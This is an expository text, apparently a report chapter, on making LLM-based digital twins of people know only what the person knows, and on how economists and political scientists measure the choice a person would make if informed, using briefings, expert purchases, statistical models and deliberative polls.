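The simplest way to limit a twin's knowledge is to instruct it to be ignorant, but in the ratings of real and invented products, some of the effect remained. A more precise method is to list what the person knows. In KnowSim, Lee and colleagues sort concepts into three groups: those the simulated user is unaware of and can't bring up, those it struggles with and makes realistic errors on, and those it knows well and applies correctly.

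How the developer writes such limits makes a large difference. Zhang tested such limits in 480 role-playing scenes. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks the character what they said. To account for guessing, Zhang made a second version of each scene with a different hidden fact. The score is the share of replies that mention the hidden fact from their own version of the scene, minus the share that mention the fact from the other version.

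When the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke, 11 open-weight models scored 66.7 percentage points. Adding a sentence that the character did not speak the language lowered this score by 32.7 points. In a second experiment, attaching a note to the event itself, instead of listing separately who perceived what, reduced the use of unheard speech, foreign speech and unseen actions by 18 to 33 points. For a twin, this suggests putting "Dana has not compared the ingredients" next to the products instead of in a long profile at the top.

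The leaks also affected what the characters did. Four models had to choose which of two places a character would search, and changing a fact the character could not know shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked in the main test, but this depended partly on the format. Changing the layout, the character description and the wording together raised leakage from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point. A tester should therefore check a twin in the exact format in which people will use it.

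The leak stopped when the models were given only what the character could observe, but a developer can't remove knowledge of the painkiller's ingredient from the base model this way. Listing facts that Dana doesn't know can make the leak worse, because an entry such as "Dana does not know that both boxes contain ibuprofen" puts the fact in the twin's input. Stating what Dana believes, such as "Dana thinks the store brand works about half the time", is probably safer if the tester has measured this belief.

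### A restricted memory of the text

If a text contains all the relevant information, a developer can limit how much of it the model keeps. Balog and Bakken (2026) tried this on Norwegian reading tests in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. In their data, 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 texts. Most questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, and 668 asked pupils to locate information in the text.

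The researchers split the data into two halves, keeping classmates together. One half, with 1,198 pupils, was the target for the simulations. They used the other half to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ. For each pupil in the target half, they asked a model to answer the same questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and reminded it that the student may make mistakes.

The pupils answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 95.6 to 98.5 percent for the six models. The models' scores were also much too similar to each other. On a measure of distance between score distributions, where 0 means identical, the two groups of pupils were 0.006 apart, while the models were 0.634 to 0.773 away from the pupils. Random guessing, at 0.518, was closer to the pupils than any model was.

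In Balog and Bakken's alternative, the model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers using only its notes. In the *single-pass* version, it keeps up to four facts from one reading and uses them for all the questions. In the *scanning* version, it sees each question first and keeps up to two facts that seem relevant to it. The researchers took these limits from psychological research on working memory and did not tune them to the pupils' answers.

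| Model | Gap in average score, instruction only | Gap, single-pass | Gap, scanning | Correlation with pupils' question difficulty, scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 points | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.455 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.454 |
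| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.285 |

With only an instruction, the more capable models were less realistic. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 98.5 percent correctly and the smaller Flash-Lite 97.2 percent. The instruction doesn't limit how much of the text the model sees or how well it reads, so a better reader finds more answers than a child would. Scanning does little to prevent this, probably because a capable model can pick out the two facts that contain the answer. The single-pass limit helps more because the model has to choose its facts before it sees the question. Capability doesn't explain all the remaining differences, since the results of Mixtral, an older model, were almost as far from the pupils' results as GPT-5.4's were.

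The correlations in the last column measure how far the questions that are hard for a simulation are also hard for the pupils. Scanning gave the highest value for every model, but even random guessing reached 0.409, probably because true-or-false questions are easy to guess and questions with several correct boxes are hard for everyone. The single-pass results were all lower than that, at 0.377 or less, while the two groups of real pupils correlated at 0.895.

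The memory limit therefore reproduces a group's scores well but is poor at reproducing what a particular child misses. Balog and Bakken aimed only to match the group, and they gave every simulated pupil the same description. They also acknowledge that a capable model still selects the facts and writes them down accurately, whereas a child may remember an irrelevant detail or get the point wrong. A tester could adapt the method for individual twins by asking each person what they remember from a leaflet and giving the twin only those points.

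### A second model as supervisor

Kang and colleagues propose that one model could control what another uses. Their *tandem models* combine an ordinary assistant model with a pretrained model that has not yet been trained further to become an assistant. The pretrained model writes several possible next turns in a conversation, and the assistant picks one but may not change it.

The researchers built this system and tested it on conversations. In dialogues about bookings, they compared simulated and real people's sequences of three conversational acts, such as requests and answers. The tandem's distance from real people was 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for three pretrained models alone and 0.321 to 0.389 for their further-trained versions. None of the tests measured whether the simulated person knew too much.

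Controlling the twin's knowledge is only a proposal, which Kang and colleagues say they are exploring. The supervisor would estimate the probability that someone with the person's background knows a fact or method. If it estimated a 40 percent chance that Dana knows about the ingredient, then 40 percent of the time it would accept an answer that uses the fact. The rest of the time, it would prompt the first model again with an instruction not to use the fact.

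An advantage of the proposal is that a pretrained model already produces many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. But after a rejection, the proposal relies on an instruction to ignore a fact, which often fails. The supervisor's estimates also need checking against real people. And if the supervisor made a new random decision for every question, Dana's twin could know about the ingredient on Monday and not on Tuesday. Kang and colleagues recommend adding any newly generated trait to the prompt before asking further questions, and a developer could do the same with each decision about a fact.

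### Fine-tuning on real people's mistakes

A developer can also train the model on real people's mistakes. Much of this work concerns mathematics students, according to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026). In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 60 people. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the records of 100 or 200 people in the same field, so that it learned common mistakes. They then trained a copy further on each student's own records.

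| Task | Students | GPT-5.4 with the student's profile in its prompt | Individually trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a chess player's next move | 30 | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| Write English essays with a learner's pattern of errors (0 to 1) | 15 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Predict which of four answers a mathematics student gave | 15 | 61.2% | 63.8% |

In chess, most of the advantage over GPT-5.4 seems to come from learning how people at a given level play rather than from individual training. Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's skill rating, was right 45.4 percent of the time. In mathematics, each student had 66 held-out questions, so the difference is about 26 answers out of 990.

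Individual training also needs many records. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 per chess player, 153 per mathematics student and 73 per English learner. A tester will rarely have that many examples of Dana making choices without a relevant fact. A chess move also depends on knowledge, calculation and taste, so a tester can't tell from a better prediction which of these the training improved.

Another test is whether a trained or prompted mistake lasts. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) treats a misconception as a persistent pattern of reasoning and examines whether a simulated one stays stable during an interaction. If Dana's twin is given a list of her beliefs and says that store brands contain half the dose, but gives up the belief as soon as someone asks "Are you sure?", the list has changed little beyond the twin's first answer.

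### Ignorant of the wrong things

A developer who only wants a twin to know less can easily make it ignorant of the wrong facts. Suppose Dana knows 6 of 10 relevant facts. A program picks 6 facts at random for her twin to know and makes it ignore the other 4. The twin now has exactly her level of knowledge, but on average its status matches hers on only 5.2 of the 10 facts. If a person knows a share *k* of the facts and the twin knows an equal share chosen at random, the expected match is

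$$k^2 + (1-k)^2$$

A twin with all the facts matches Dana on 6 of them. When a person knows more than half of the relevant facts but not all of them, withholding facts from the twin at random makes it less like that person, even though it corrects the group's average. The tandem proposal has the same weakness if the supervisor is given only Dana's background, because an estimate of 40 percent for people with that background does not show whether she is among the 40 percent.

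Balog and Bakken tested a version of this. They randomly changed some of two models' correct answers to wrong ones, about 29 percent of them for Llama, until the average score matched the pupils'. The gap in average score nearly disappeared, and the distribution of scores was almost as realistic as with the single-pass memory limit. But the rank correlation with how difficult the pupils found each question was only 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with about 0.30 for both with the memory limit. The ordinary correlations were closer, at 0.22 and 0.27 compared with 0.30 with the memory limit.

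Telling a model directly to act as a weaker student was unreliable. Balog and Bakken told both models to play a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. Gemini's gap fell to 7.3 points, but Llama's hardly changed, at 27.7 points.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an "epistemic boundary", a specification of the concepts and strategies a learner can use, along with their gaps and misconceptions. A simulated student should neither use expert shortcuts outside this boundary nor answer at random. A tester can check a digital twin on both sides of the boundary with individual facts, some that the person knows and some that they don't. If the twin stops using the painkiller's ingredient but also stops using the dose, which Dana knows, the limit on its knowledge is too broad.

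Zhang's scenes included controls in which the character did have the information. A prompt that had the models list things from the character's point of view before replying reduced leaks by 64.7 percent. The models' use of information the character had fell by only 2 points, so the prompt mostly removed knowledge the character lacked.

### Private experience and knowledge without words

To account for Dana's bad reaction to the store brand, the tester can ask her in advance whether any medicine has ever given her a bad reaction, and add her answer to the prompt, including the product and the date. If she mentions the reaction only when explaining a purchase, the tester should use it to predict later purchases, because predicting the same purchase from her explanation would be circular. The three-run comparison works here too. The twin should switch to the branded box when the tester adds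 Dana's history, and switch back when the tester replaces it with the history of someone who had no trouble with the store-brand tablets.

People also have *tacit* knowledge, which they use without being able to describe it. For example, Dana may recognize from the feel of a headache that it will turn into a migraine and buy a stronger tablet. Text is a poor source of such knowledge. Kang and colleagues point out that language models learn from what people write about their actions and have no direct record of the actions themselves.

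Past behavior can convey some of what people can't explain, which may be one reason 13 lottery choices predicted people better than their written instructions did. In one chess position that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration, three players made three different moves. GPT-5.4 had a written record of each player's recent games and got all three wrong, while the individually trained models got all three right. On average, though, those models were right about half the time.

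Examples help only if they include what the person was responding to. A hundred receipts show that Dana sometimes buys the stronger tablets, but not how her head felt each time. If one headache in four turns into a migraine, and nothing in the twin's data distinguishes those days, the twin can do no better than predict the ordinary tablets every time, which is right in 75 percent of cases. Kinzinger and Hartmann call every digital twin "by design a lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person. But a twin that shops for Dana could get the missing information by asking her how her head feels before it buys anything.

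## Measuring the choice a person would make if informed

A tester who wants to score Dana's twin against her informed choice must first estimate that choice. Economists and political scientists faced this problem long before digital twins existed. They have asked people again after giving them the facts, given the facts to a randomly chosen part of a group, observed what experts choose, and used statistics to model how choices vary with knowledge.

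### Asking again after a briefing

Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, call a vote "correct" if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information, whatever the researchers think of the candidate. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk describe the experiment in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*. Participants followed a mock presidential primary and voted. They then received complete information about two of the candidates and said whether they would keep their vote or switch. About two-thirds kept it.

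A Rutgers University account of these mock elections gives the figure as about 70 percent. It also describes how, in a primary with four candidates, a computer picked a rival whose views closely resembled those of the candidate the voter had chosen. The researchers encouraged participants to change their minds without embarrassment if the new information justified it.

Because of these details, the third of participants who switched is only a rough estimate of the share of divergent cases. A close rival makes the test demanding, because a small difference between the candidates can tip the choice. But someone who would have preferred one of the other two candidates still counts as having voted correctly, because she never studies them. The encouragement makes people less likely to defend their first answer, though it may also make them think the researchers want them to switch.

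Briefing every voter takes too long for a national survey, so Lau and Redlawsk also calculated correct votes from survey answers. The calculation uses the voter's views, the importance of each issue to that voter, and experts' judgment of where the candidates stand. Lau and colleagues later drew the voter's views from questions on party identification, policies, social groups, the candidates' personalities and the sitting president's performance.

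In the experiments, the calculation agreed with the voters' own verdicts in just over 74 percent of cases. The two would agree in 56 percent of cases by chance if each classed two-thirds of votes as correct. Lau and Redlawsk used the calculation to estimate that about 75 percent of voters voted correctly in the five US presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

The calculation takes values from the voter and facts from experts, as a twin does when predicting the informed choice. A tester could use it as a simple baseline, but it is a poor substitute for the person's own answer because a twin given the same survey answers might match the calculation merely by combining them in a similar way.

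A tester also has to measure the informed choice because some people who lack a fact may choose the same thing once they know it. People often rely on shortcuts, such as a candidate's party or an endorsement from a group they trust. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, found that shortcuts generally made a correct vote more likely among people who knew a lot about politics and less likely among novices. A shopper who has never read a label but follows a pharmacist friend's advice may already be buying what she would buy if she were informed.

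### Giving the facts to a random part of the group

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) studied the choice between incandescent light bulbs and compact fluorescent ones, which use about a quarter of the electricity and last about eight times as long. Their main experiment had 1,533 participants from a nationwide US panel. Each received a budget of 10 dollars and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescent bulbs at 15 combinations of prices. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random, shipped the chosen bulbs and charged the price, so participants had a reason to choose what they really wanted.

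| Group | Share of participants | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | The number of bulbs in US buildings, and trends in bulb sales |
| Positive | 35% | The costs of both types of bulb, and one of the control screens |
| Balanced | 35% | The costs, and two drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs: they contain mercury and take longer to warm up |

The cost screen showed that eight years of light cost 56 dollars with incandescent bulbs and 16 dollars with a fluorescent one, including electricity. When the packages had the same price, about 77 percent of the people who read the screen chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The screen raised the amount they were willing to pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of 2.30 dollars.

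The price list also shows the range of price differences at which the information reverses each participant's choice. For example, a participant might at first want the fluorescent bulb only if it is at least $1 cheaper but, once informed, be willing to pay up to $2 more for it. That participant is a divergent case at every price difference in between.

Random assignment doesn't ensure that the screens affect people only by informing them. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that their information is a "pure nudge", meaning that it gives people the facts, draws attention to them and has no other effect. They call this "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach". If the cost screen had worked by making fluorescent bulbs seem like the answer the researchers wanted, the balanced screens should have had a weaker effect, since they also gave reasons against the bulb. Their effects differed by only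 0.35 dollars, which is not statistically significant.

The researchers also checked whether people defended their first answers. Some participants in the positive and balanced groups, 15 percent of the whole sample, skipped the first round of choices and so had no earlier answer to defend. If the others had held back to seem consistent, this group should have been willing to pay more than they were for the fluorescent bulb. It was willing to pay $0.44 less (standard error $0.76), again not a significant difference, with a 95 percent interval from $1.93 less to $1.05 more. The researchers therefore found no sign that people defended their first answers, but doing so could still have hidden as much as a dollar of the effect.

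In a second experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky gave similar cost information to a random half of 1,087 shoppers in four home improvement stores. The share who bought fluorescent bulbs rose by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −5.0 to 5.8. An extra 20 percent discount raised the share by about 10 points, so the shoppers did respond to price. The stores already displayed information about electricity use, so the control group may have known more than the control group in the online experiment. The shelves also held hundreds of different packages, which may have made the new information harder to apply. A twin could therefore correctly predict what Dana would choose after a briefing at home, but be wrong about what she would choose in a store after hearing the same fact.

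### Using experts as stand-ins

A researcher who cannot brief anyone can instead observe people who already know the facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues use the purchases of pharmacists and physicians to approximate what shoppers would buy with perfect information. Their data come from a panel of US households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011. Store brands made up 91 percent of pharmacists' purchases, compared with 74 percent for the average household. Among people with similar incomes and other demographics who shop at the same time and place, they estimate that being a pharmacist or physician raises the probability of choosing a store brand by 15 percentage points.

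The method assumes that the experts differ from other shoppers only in what they know. Several comparisons make this more plausible here:

- Pharmacists might get discounts or free samples at work. But the effect of a medical occupation remained large among people who were no longer employed.
- They might want different products. But healthcare workers bought much the same active ingredients and forms of tablet as everyone else.
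- Well-informed shoppers might simply be thriftier. But people who knew more about the ingredients of headache remedies were no more likely to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda.

The assumption fits less well with the finding that chefs were 11 percentage points more likely than comparable shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies, although their training doesn't cover medicine. They may have learned from food that store brands are often equivalent and assumed the same of medicines. They may also differ from other shoppers in some way the researchers did not measure. If so, pharmacists could differ in unmeasured ways too.

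The 91 percent may include purchases made by others in the household, so it only approximates what pharmacists choose for themselves. Pharmacists who lived alone bought store brands 95 percent of the time, but that figure comes from only 109 purchases by 22 people.

The gap between experts and others could also understate the effect of knowledge. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that physicians may care more than other people about the quality of medicine. If the national brand were slightly better, this preference would push physicians towards it and narrow the gap.

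Any method that informs people may also change how much they benefit from the product. If Dana's belief in the brand makes its tablets work better for her, telling her about the ingredient could take away some of the relief she was paying for. Her earlier purchase would then not have been simply a mistake, although her informed choice would still be a real one. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that information has no such effect, but note that drugs are known for brand-related placebo effects.

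### Modeling the effect of knowledge

A statistical model doesn't need a group of experts. It can use everyone in a survey, from the least to the best informed. Bronnenberg and colleagues fit an equation of this form:

$$\Pr(\text{store brand}) = \alpha + \beta K + \gamma X + \rho Z$$

Here *K* is the share of active ingredients the shopper can name, *X* stands for traits such as income and age, and *Z* stands for the store chain, local market and quarter. The researchers estimate the Greek letters from the data. For headache remedies, *β* is 0.19, a 19-point gap between shoppers who can name every ingredient and comparable shoppers who can name none.

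To estimate informed choices, the researcher sets *K* to 1 for everyone and leaves everything else unchanged. The average respondent knew 59 percent of the ingredients, so full knowledge would add about 0.19 × 0.41, or 8 percentage points, and raise the store brands' share from 74 to roughly 82 percent.

This is well below the pharmacists' 91 percent. Pharmacists know more than ingredient names, including how manufacturers test medicines, so the two methods estimate the choices people would make with different amounts of information. In another version of the model, shoppers who knew all the ingredients and also firmly believed that store brands are just as safe were 35 points more likely to buy them. The meaning of "informed" therefore depends on which facts the researcher includes.

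Bronnenberg and colleagues compare their approach to that of Bartels (1996), who studied voters. According to Lau and Redlawsk, Bartels showed that information affects the preferences of otherwise similar people in politically consequential ways. They also cite Althaus (1998) for the point that individual errors may not cancel out, even in a large electorate, if they aren't random.

In politics, the same information may move different people in opposite directions. A model can allow for this by estimating the effect of knowledge separately for each group. These invented figures concern a steel tariff.

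| Voters | Share of electorate | Support now | Support among well-informed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworkers' families | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 46% | 40% |

The model assigns each uninformed voter the opinions of well-informed people in the same group. It predicts that total support would fall by 6 points if everyone were well informed, but support among steelworkers' families would rise by 10.

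The prediction fails if some trait that the survey did not measure affects both knowledge and choice. Bronnenberg and colleagues mention that people who want to save money may both buy store brands and take the time to read labels. Suppose that 50 of 100 shoppers are thrifty. Forty of the thrifty shoppers know about the ingredient, compared with 10 of the others. Thrifty shoppers buy the store brand 90 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, and knowing the fact makes no difference to either. The store brand's share is then

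$$\frac{40(0.9)+10(0.3)}{50}=78\% \qquad \frac{10(0.9)+40(0.3)}{50}=42\%$$

among those who know the fact and those who don't, respectively. A model that did not include thrift would find an effect of 36 percentage points where there is none. Adding income to the model helps only as far as income predicts thrift.

### Estimates for one person and for a group

To score Dana's twin on her informed choice, the tester needs to know what Dana herself would choose, but most of these methods can show only what people like her would choose.

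| Method | For one person | For a group | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief everyone and ask again | The person's second choice | The share who switch | The briefing only informs, and people do not defend their first answer |
| Brief a random half, one choice each | Nothing | The average effect | The briefing only informs |
| Observe experts | Nothing | The share who choose each option | Experts differ only in knowledge |
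| Model the effect of knowledge | A probability | The predicted shares | No unmeasured trait affects both knowledge and choice |
| Calculate from survey answers | A calculated choice | The share of informed choices | The calculation weighs the reasons as the person would |

Testers can easily mistake a model's probability for an individual's answer. If the model gives members of steelworkers' families an 80 percent probability of supporting the tariff, a tester might record "support" as the informed choice of every member. That would be wrong for one in five of them, and the test would penalize a twin for correctly identifying those exceptions.

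The randomized experiment by Allcott and Taubinsky also shows how individual choices changed, because most participants chose both before and after reading. About 36 percent of those who read the cost screen became willing to pay between 1 and 10 dollars more for the fluorescent bulb, so few people changed by exactly the average effect of 2.30 dollars.

A tester can use the group methods to check the individual one. Suppose the tester briefs 100 shoppers about the ingredient, and the share who pick the store brand rises from 74 to 99 percent. Even pharmacists choose it only 91 percent of the time, so the briefing may have pushed shoppers toward the store brand as well as informed them. The comparison is imperfect because the pharmacists' figure comes from real purchases at varying prices, but a large difference is a good reason to reread the briefing for loaded wording.

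### What discussion adds to the facts

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. The organizers give a questionnaire to a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then meet, discuss the issue in small moderated groups, and question experts and politicians. At the end, they answer the questionnaire again.

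The change between the two questionnaires includes the effect of the facts, but it can also reflect the arguments participants hear, the people they meet whom the policy would affect, and what the rest of their group thinks. One participant might change her answer because she learns how much a policy costs, while another who already knew the cost might change hers because she finds it awkward to disagree with a group of strangers.

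These influences may be welcome when advising a government, since citizens arguably should hear each other's reasons. But they are a problem for a twin test, where the only change should be that the person learns the missing facts. If a man in Dana's group describes how a store-brand tablet made him ill, her second choice reflects his story as well as what she learned about the ingredient. In a different group, she might have chosen differently after reading the same briefing.

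A tester can measure how much discussion adds by randomly assigning people either to read the briefing or to read and discuss it. If 45 of 100 people switch their choice after only reading and 60 of 100 switch after also discussing, the discussion accounts for 15 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from the facts, because discussion can help people understand the briefing. If both groups do equally well on a comprehension test, better understanding is a less likely explanation, and the extra switches probably come from arguments or social pressure. To measure the informed choice itself, a tester should have people read the briefing and choose alone.

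### Preparing the briefing

A briefing for a twin test needs only a short list of facts, but the tester can influence the result in many ways when choosing and wording them. The following procedure limits that influence.

1. **Fix the facts before collecting any choices.** The tester writes down each fact, its source, the date by which it was available and the decision it bears on.
2. **Have opposing reviewers check the text.** For the painkillers, one reviewer could work for the brand's manufacturer and the other for a consumer organization. Each marks statements that are false, misleading or missing. The tester publishes the final text and any objections that remain.
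3. **Leave out advice.** "Both boxes contain 200 mg of ibuprofen per tablet" states a fact, while "You don't need to pay more for the same thing" also tells Dana what to conclude.
4. **Include people who already know the facts.** If they change their choices as often as everyone else after reading the briefing, it is doing something other than supplying missing facts. It may be reminding them of something they had not thought about, or it may be persuading them.
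5. **Give a comparison group an irrelevant text of similar length.**
6. **Test comprehension, then record the choice.** The test should require people to use the fact as well as repeat it.
7. **Repeat the informed choice later.**

Opposing reviewers are useful even when the facts seem simple. In a footnote, Bronnenberg and colleagues mention a generic antidepressant that US regulators found less effective than the branded version, probably because the coatings differed. They also mention a 2006 recall of store-brand painkillers, some of which could contain metal fragments. The manufacturer's reviewer would want the recall in the briefing. The consumer organization's reviewer might reply that one old incident is little evidence of the risk today, and that including it would frighten people more than the risk justifies.

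Both sides have a point, and the tester may not be able to satisfy both. The tester can include the recall along with the best available estimate of how often such defects occur in each kind of product. If nobody has a reliable estimate, the tester can prepare two briefings, one with the recall and one without, and give each to a random half of the participants. If both groups choose the same boxes, the dispute doesn't matter for the test. Otherwise, the tester should report two informed choices, each with its list of facts, because there is no neutral way to choose between them.

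The light bulb experiment shows why comprehension needs careful testing. At the end of the cost screen, participants were asked for the total saving, which was 40 dollars. On the first attempt 64 percent typed the correct answer, rising to 73 percent after a second attempt and 89 percent after they were shown the answer. But in a survey at the end, only about 30 percent of the people who had read the screen put the saving on electricity alone between 36 and 40 dollars. The correct figure was 36, but Allcott and Taubinsky count answers up to 40 because some people apparently included the saving on replacement bulbs.

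A person can evidently copy a number from a screen but not believe or remember it a few minutes later. The effect of the information was 34 percent larger among people with correct beliefs at the end. This suggests that the full group's second choices understate how much the facts would change the choices of people who believed and remembered them. However, the people who remembered the figure may also have been more interested in saving money.

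It would be better to ask Dana "If the branded tablet relieves a headache, how likely is the store brand to relieve it too?" than "What does the store brand contain?" If she reads that the ingredients are identical and still answers 50 percent, she has understood the sentence but not accepted what it implies. The tester should not pressure her to change that answer, and should record her second choice as one made after reading the briefing, with her belief unchanged. Excluding everyone like her would leave only people who trust the briefing, so the result would no longer represent the original group.

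### The reliability of informed choices

People's inconsistency affects their informed choices as well as their actual ones, so some people will look like divergent cases purely by chance if the tester asks for each choice only once. Suppose both choices have the same test-retest agreement *t*, and a share *d* of people are truly divergent. With two options and independent errors, the share whose two recorded choices differ is

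$$d\,t + (1-d)(1-t)$$

The following figures use a test-retest agreement of 85 percent, as in the repeated product choices that Deng and colleagues studied.

| Truly divergent | Recorded as divergent | Share of recorded cases that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 29% | 59% |
| 40% | 43% | 79% |

If one person in five is truly divergent, about four in ten of the cases recorded as divergent are mistakes. A twin that correctly predicts these people's usual choices will appear to fail in many of those cases. If votes were as unstable as those product choices, the same correction would reduce the share of voters who switched in the mock primary from a third to about 26 percent.

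The tester can reduce the problem by collecting each choice twice. Dana chooses on two occasions before she learns the fact and on two occasions afterwards, with about two weeks between repetitions. The tester counts her as a divergent case only if both earlier choices agree, both later choices agree, and the two pairs differ. Under the same assumptions, with 20 percent of cases truly divergent, about 94 percent of the cases that pass are genuine. However, about 29 percent of the genuine cases fail because at least one answer differs from the person's usual choice, so the tester has to recruit more people. The cases that pass also come from people with unusually stable answers, who may be easier to predict.

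The light bulb experiment gives only a rough idea of how stable such choices are. About 90 percent of its control group changed their valuations by no more than 2 dollars between the two rounds. But both rounds took place in one session, so people could remember their earlier answers, and the control group had not learned the relevant fact. Allcott and Taubinsky did not ask informed participants to choose again later.

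An informed choice could be more or less stable than an actual one. A shopper who used to pick a box almost at random may choose more consistently after learning that two tablets are equivalent, while a voter who learns good arguments for both candidates may become less certain. A tester calculating normalized accuracy for informed choices should therefore use the test-retest agreement of those choices, not of actual ones. Suppose a twin matches 72 percent of informed choices, and people repeat their informed choices 80 percent of the time and their actual choices 90 percent of the time. The correct normalized accuracy is 72/80, or 90 percent. Using the agreement for actual choices would give 72/90, or 80 percent.

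The repeat test also has to allow for forgetting. If Dana has forgotten the fact two weeks later and takes the branded box, her choice is uninformed again, so it doesn't show that her informed choice is unstable. The tester should first ask what she remembers, then show her the same briefing again and let her choose. If she understands the briefing both times but picks the store brand once and the branded box once, she may not have a settled informed choice between them. The tester can still use her answers to estimate reliability, but neither answer alone is a fair standard for judging her twin.

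## Testing whether a twin predicts how information changes a choice

When Dana learns that both boxes contain the same ingredient, she switches to the store brand. A twin that picks the store brand matches her informed choice, but the base model would probably pick it too without any data about her. A high score for matching informed choices may therefore show only that informed people tend to agree with the base model.

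A stronger test scores three predictions: what the person chooses before receiving the information, what she chooses afterwards, and whether her choice changes. The tester runs the twin in two separate conversations, one with only what Dana saw in the shop and one with the briefing added.

| | Before the briefing | After the briefing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Branded | Store brand | Switches |
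| Twin that uses the fact from the start | Store brand | Store brand | None |
| Twin that takes her for a lover of the brand | Branded | Branded | None |
| Twin that predicts the effect of the fact | Branded | Store brand | Switches |

A twin that uses the fact before being briefed correctly predicts what the person chooses once she knows it. But the briefing doesn't change its prediction, so the twin misses her switch. Scoring the change therefore exposes knowledge leakage that scoring only informed choices would reward.

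A twin can also predict the change correctly while getting both ratings wrong. If it rates the store brand two points too high both before and after the briefing, the errors cancel. A company that only wants to know the effect of a new label could still use this twin, but a proxy that acts on its ratings would buy the store brand too often.

### Baselines for predicting a change

Suppose 100 shoppers choose a box, read the briefing and choose again. At first, 60 choose the branded box and 40 choose the store brand. After reading the briefing, 20 of the 60 switch to the store brand and the other 80 shoppers keep their choice. A program that predicts no change is correct for 80 of the 100 shoppers but misses all 20 who switch.

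Two other baselines are useful. The first applies the average change seen in other people. If a third of brand buyers in another sample switched, it predicts that a random third of these brand buyers will switch. The second is the base model, given the same briefing but no personal data. In this example, it picks the store brand for everyone.

| Prediction | Correct second choices, of 100 | Switchers detected, of 20 | Brand buyers who stay recognized, of 40 | Average of the two rates |
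|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Average change of other people | About 73 | About 7 | About 27 | 50% |
| Base model with no personal data | 60 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Twin | 80 | 14 | 26 | 67.5% |

The twin has the same overall accuracy as a program that never predicts a switch. Counting only the switchers detected would be just as misleading, because the base model detects all 20 but also wrongly predicts a switch for the 40 people who stay with the brand. The tester needs both the share of switchers and the share of stayers predicted correctly. The average of these two rates is 50 percent for every baseline.

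Both rates leave out the 40 people who took the store brand from the start. None of them switches, and the base model gets them right without predicting anything about them. Counting them as non-switchers would raise the base model's average to 75 percent, close to the twin's 76, so it is best to compare only people who made the same first choice.

Even an excellent twin will miss the people who switch by chance, because personal data can't identify them. Researchers should also give the twin the irrelevant text that the comparison group receives. If the twin predicts as many switches after that text as after the briefing, it is responding to the repeated question and not to the fact in the briefing.

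The wording of the prompt can also make a model predict changes. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models received a claim, an argument for it and a reader's initial rating, and had to predict the reader's new rating. They consistently predicted a higher one, however weak the argument was. Telling the models that the rating could rise or fall fixed this. A twin should also be told that the person might not change their choice at all.

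A twin can also give a probability of switching. *Change My View?* (2026) has a model rate, from 1 to 10, whether someone who posted an opinion on Reddit will change it after a reply, and converts the rating to a probability. It then measures how much the forecasts improve on always predicting the base rate, which is the overall share of people who change:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecasts}}{\text{Brier score of the base rate}}$$

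Among the 60 brand buyers, the base rate is one third, and forecasting that rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.222. The twin in the table predicts 28 switches, of which 14 happen, and misses 6 others. If it states every prediction with certainty, its Brier score is 0.333 and its skill is −0.5, which is worse than forecasting the base rate for everyone. If it gives those 28 people a 50 percent chance of switching and the other 32 a 19 percent chance, its skill is 0.11. Both sets of forecasts divide the buyers into the same two groups, but only the more cautious set is useful as probabilities.

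### Changes of opinion after reading comments

In July 2026, Pohl and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison of real people with simulations of the same people. Their 391 participants were representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate one statement about universal basic income, one about penalty shootouts in football and one about weight loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, they read three comments from a Reddit forum where people debate each other's opinions, then rated the statement again. The study used 27 different comments and produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

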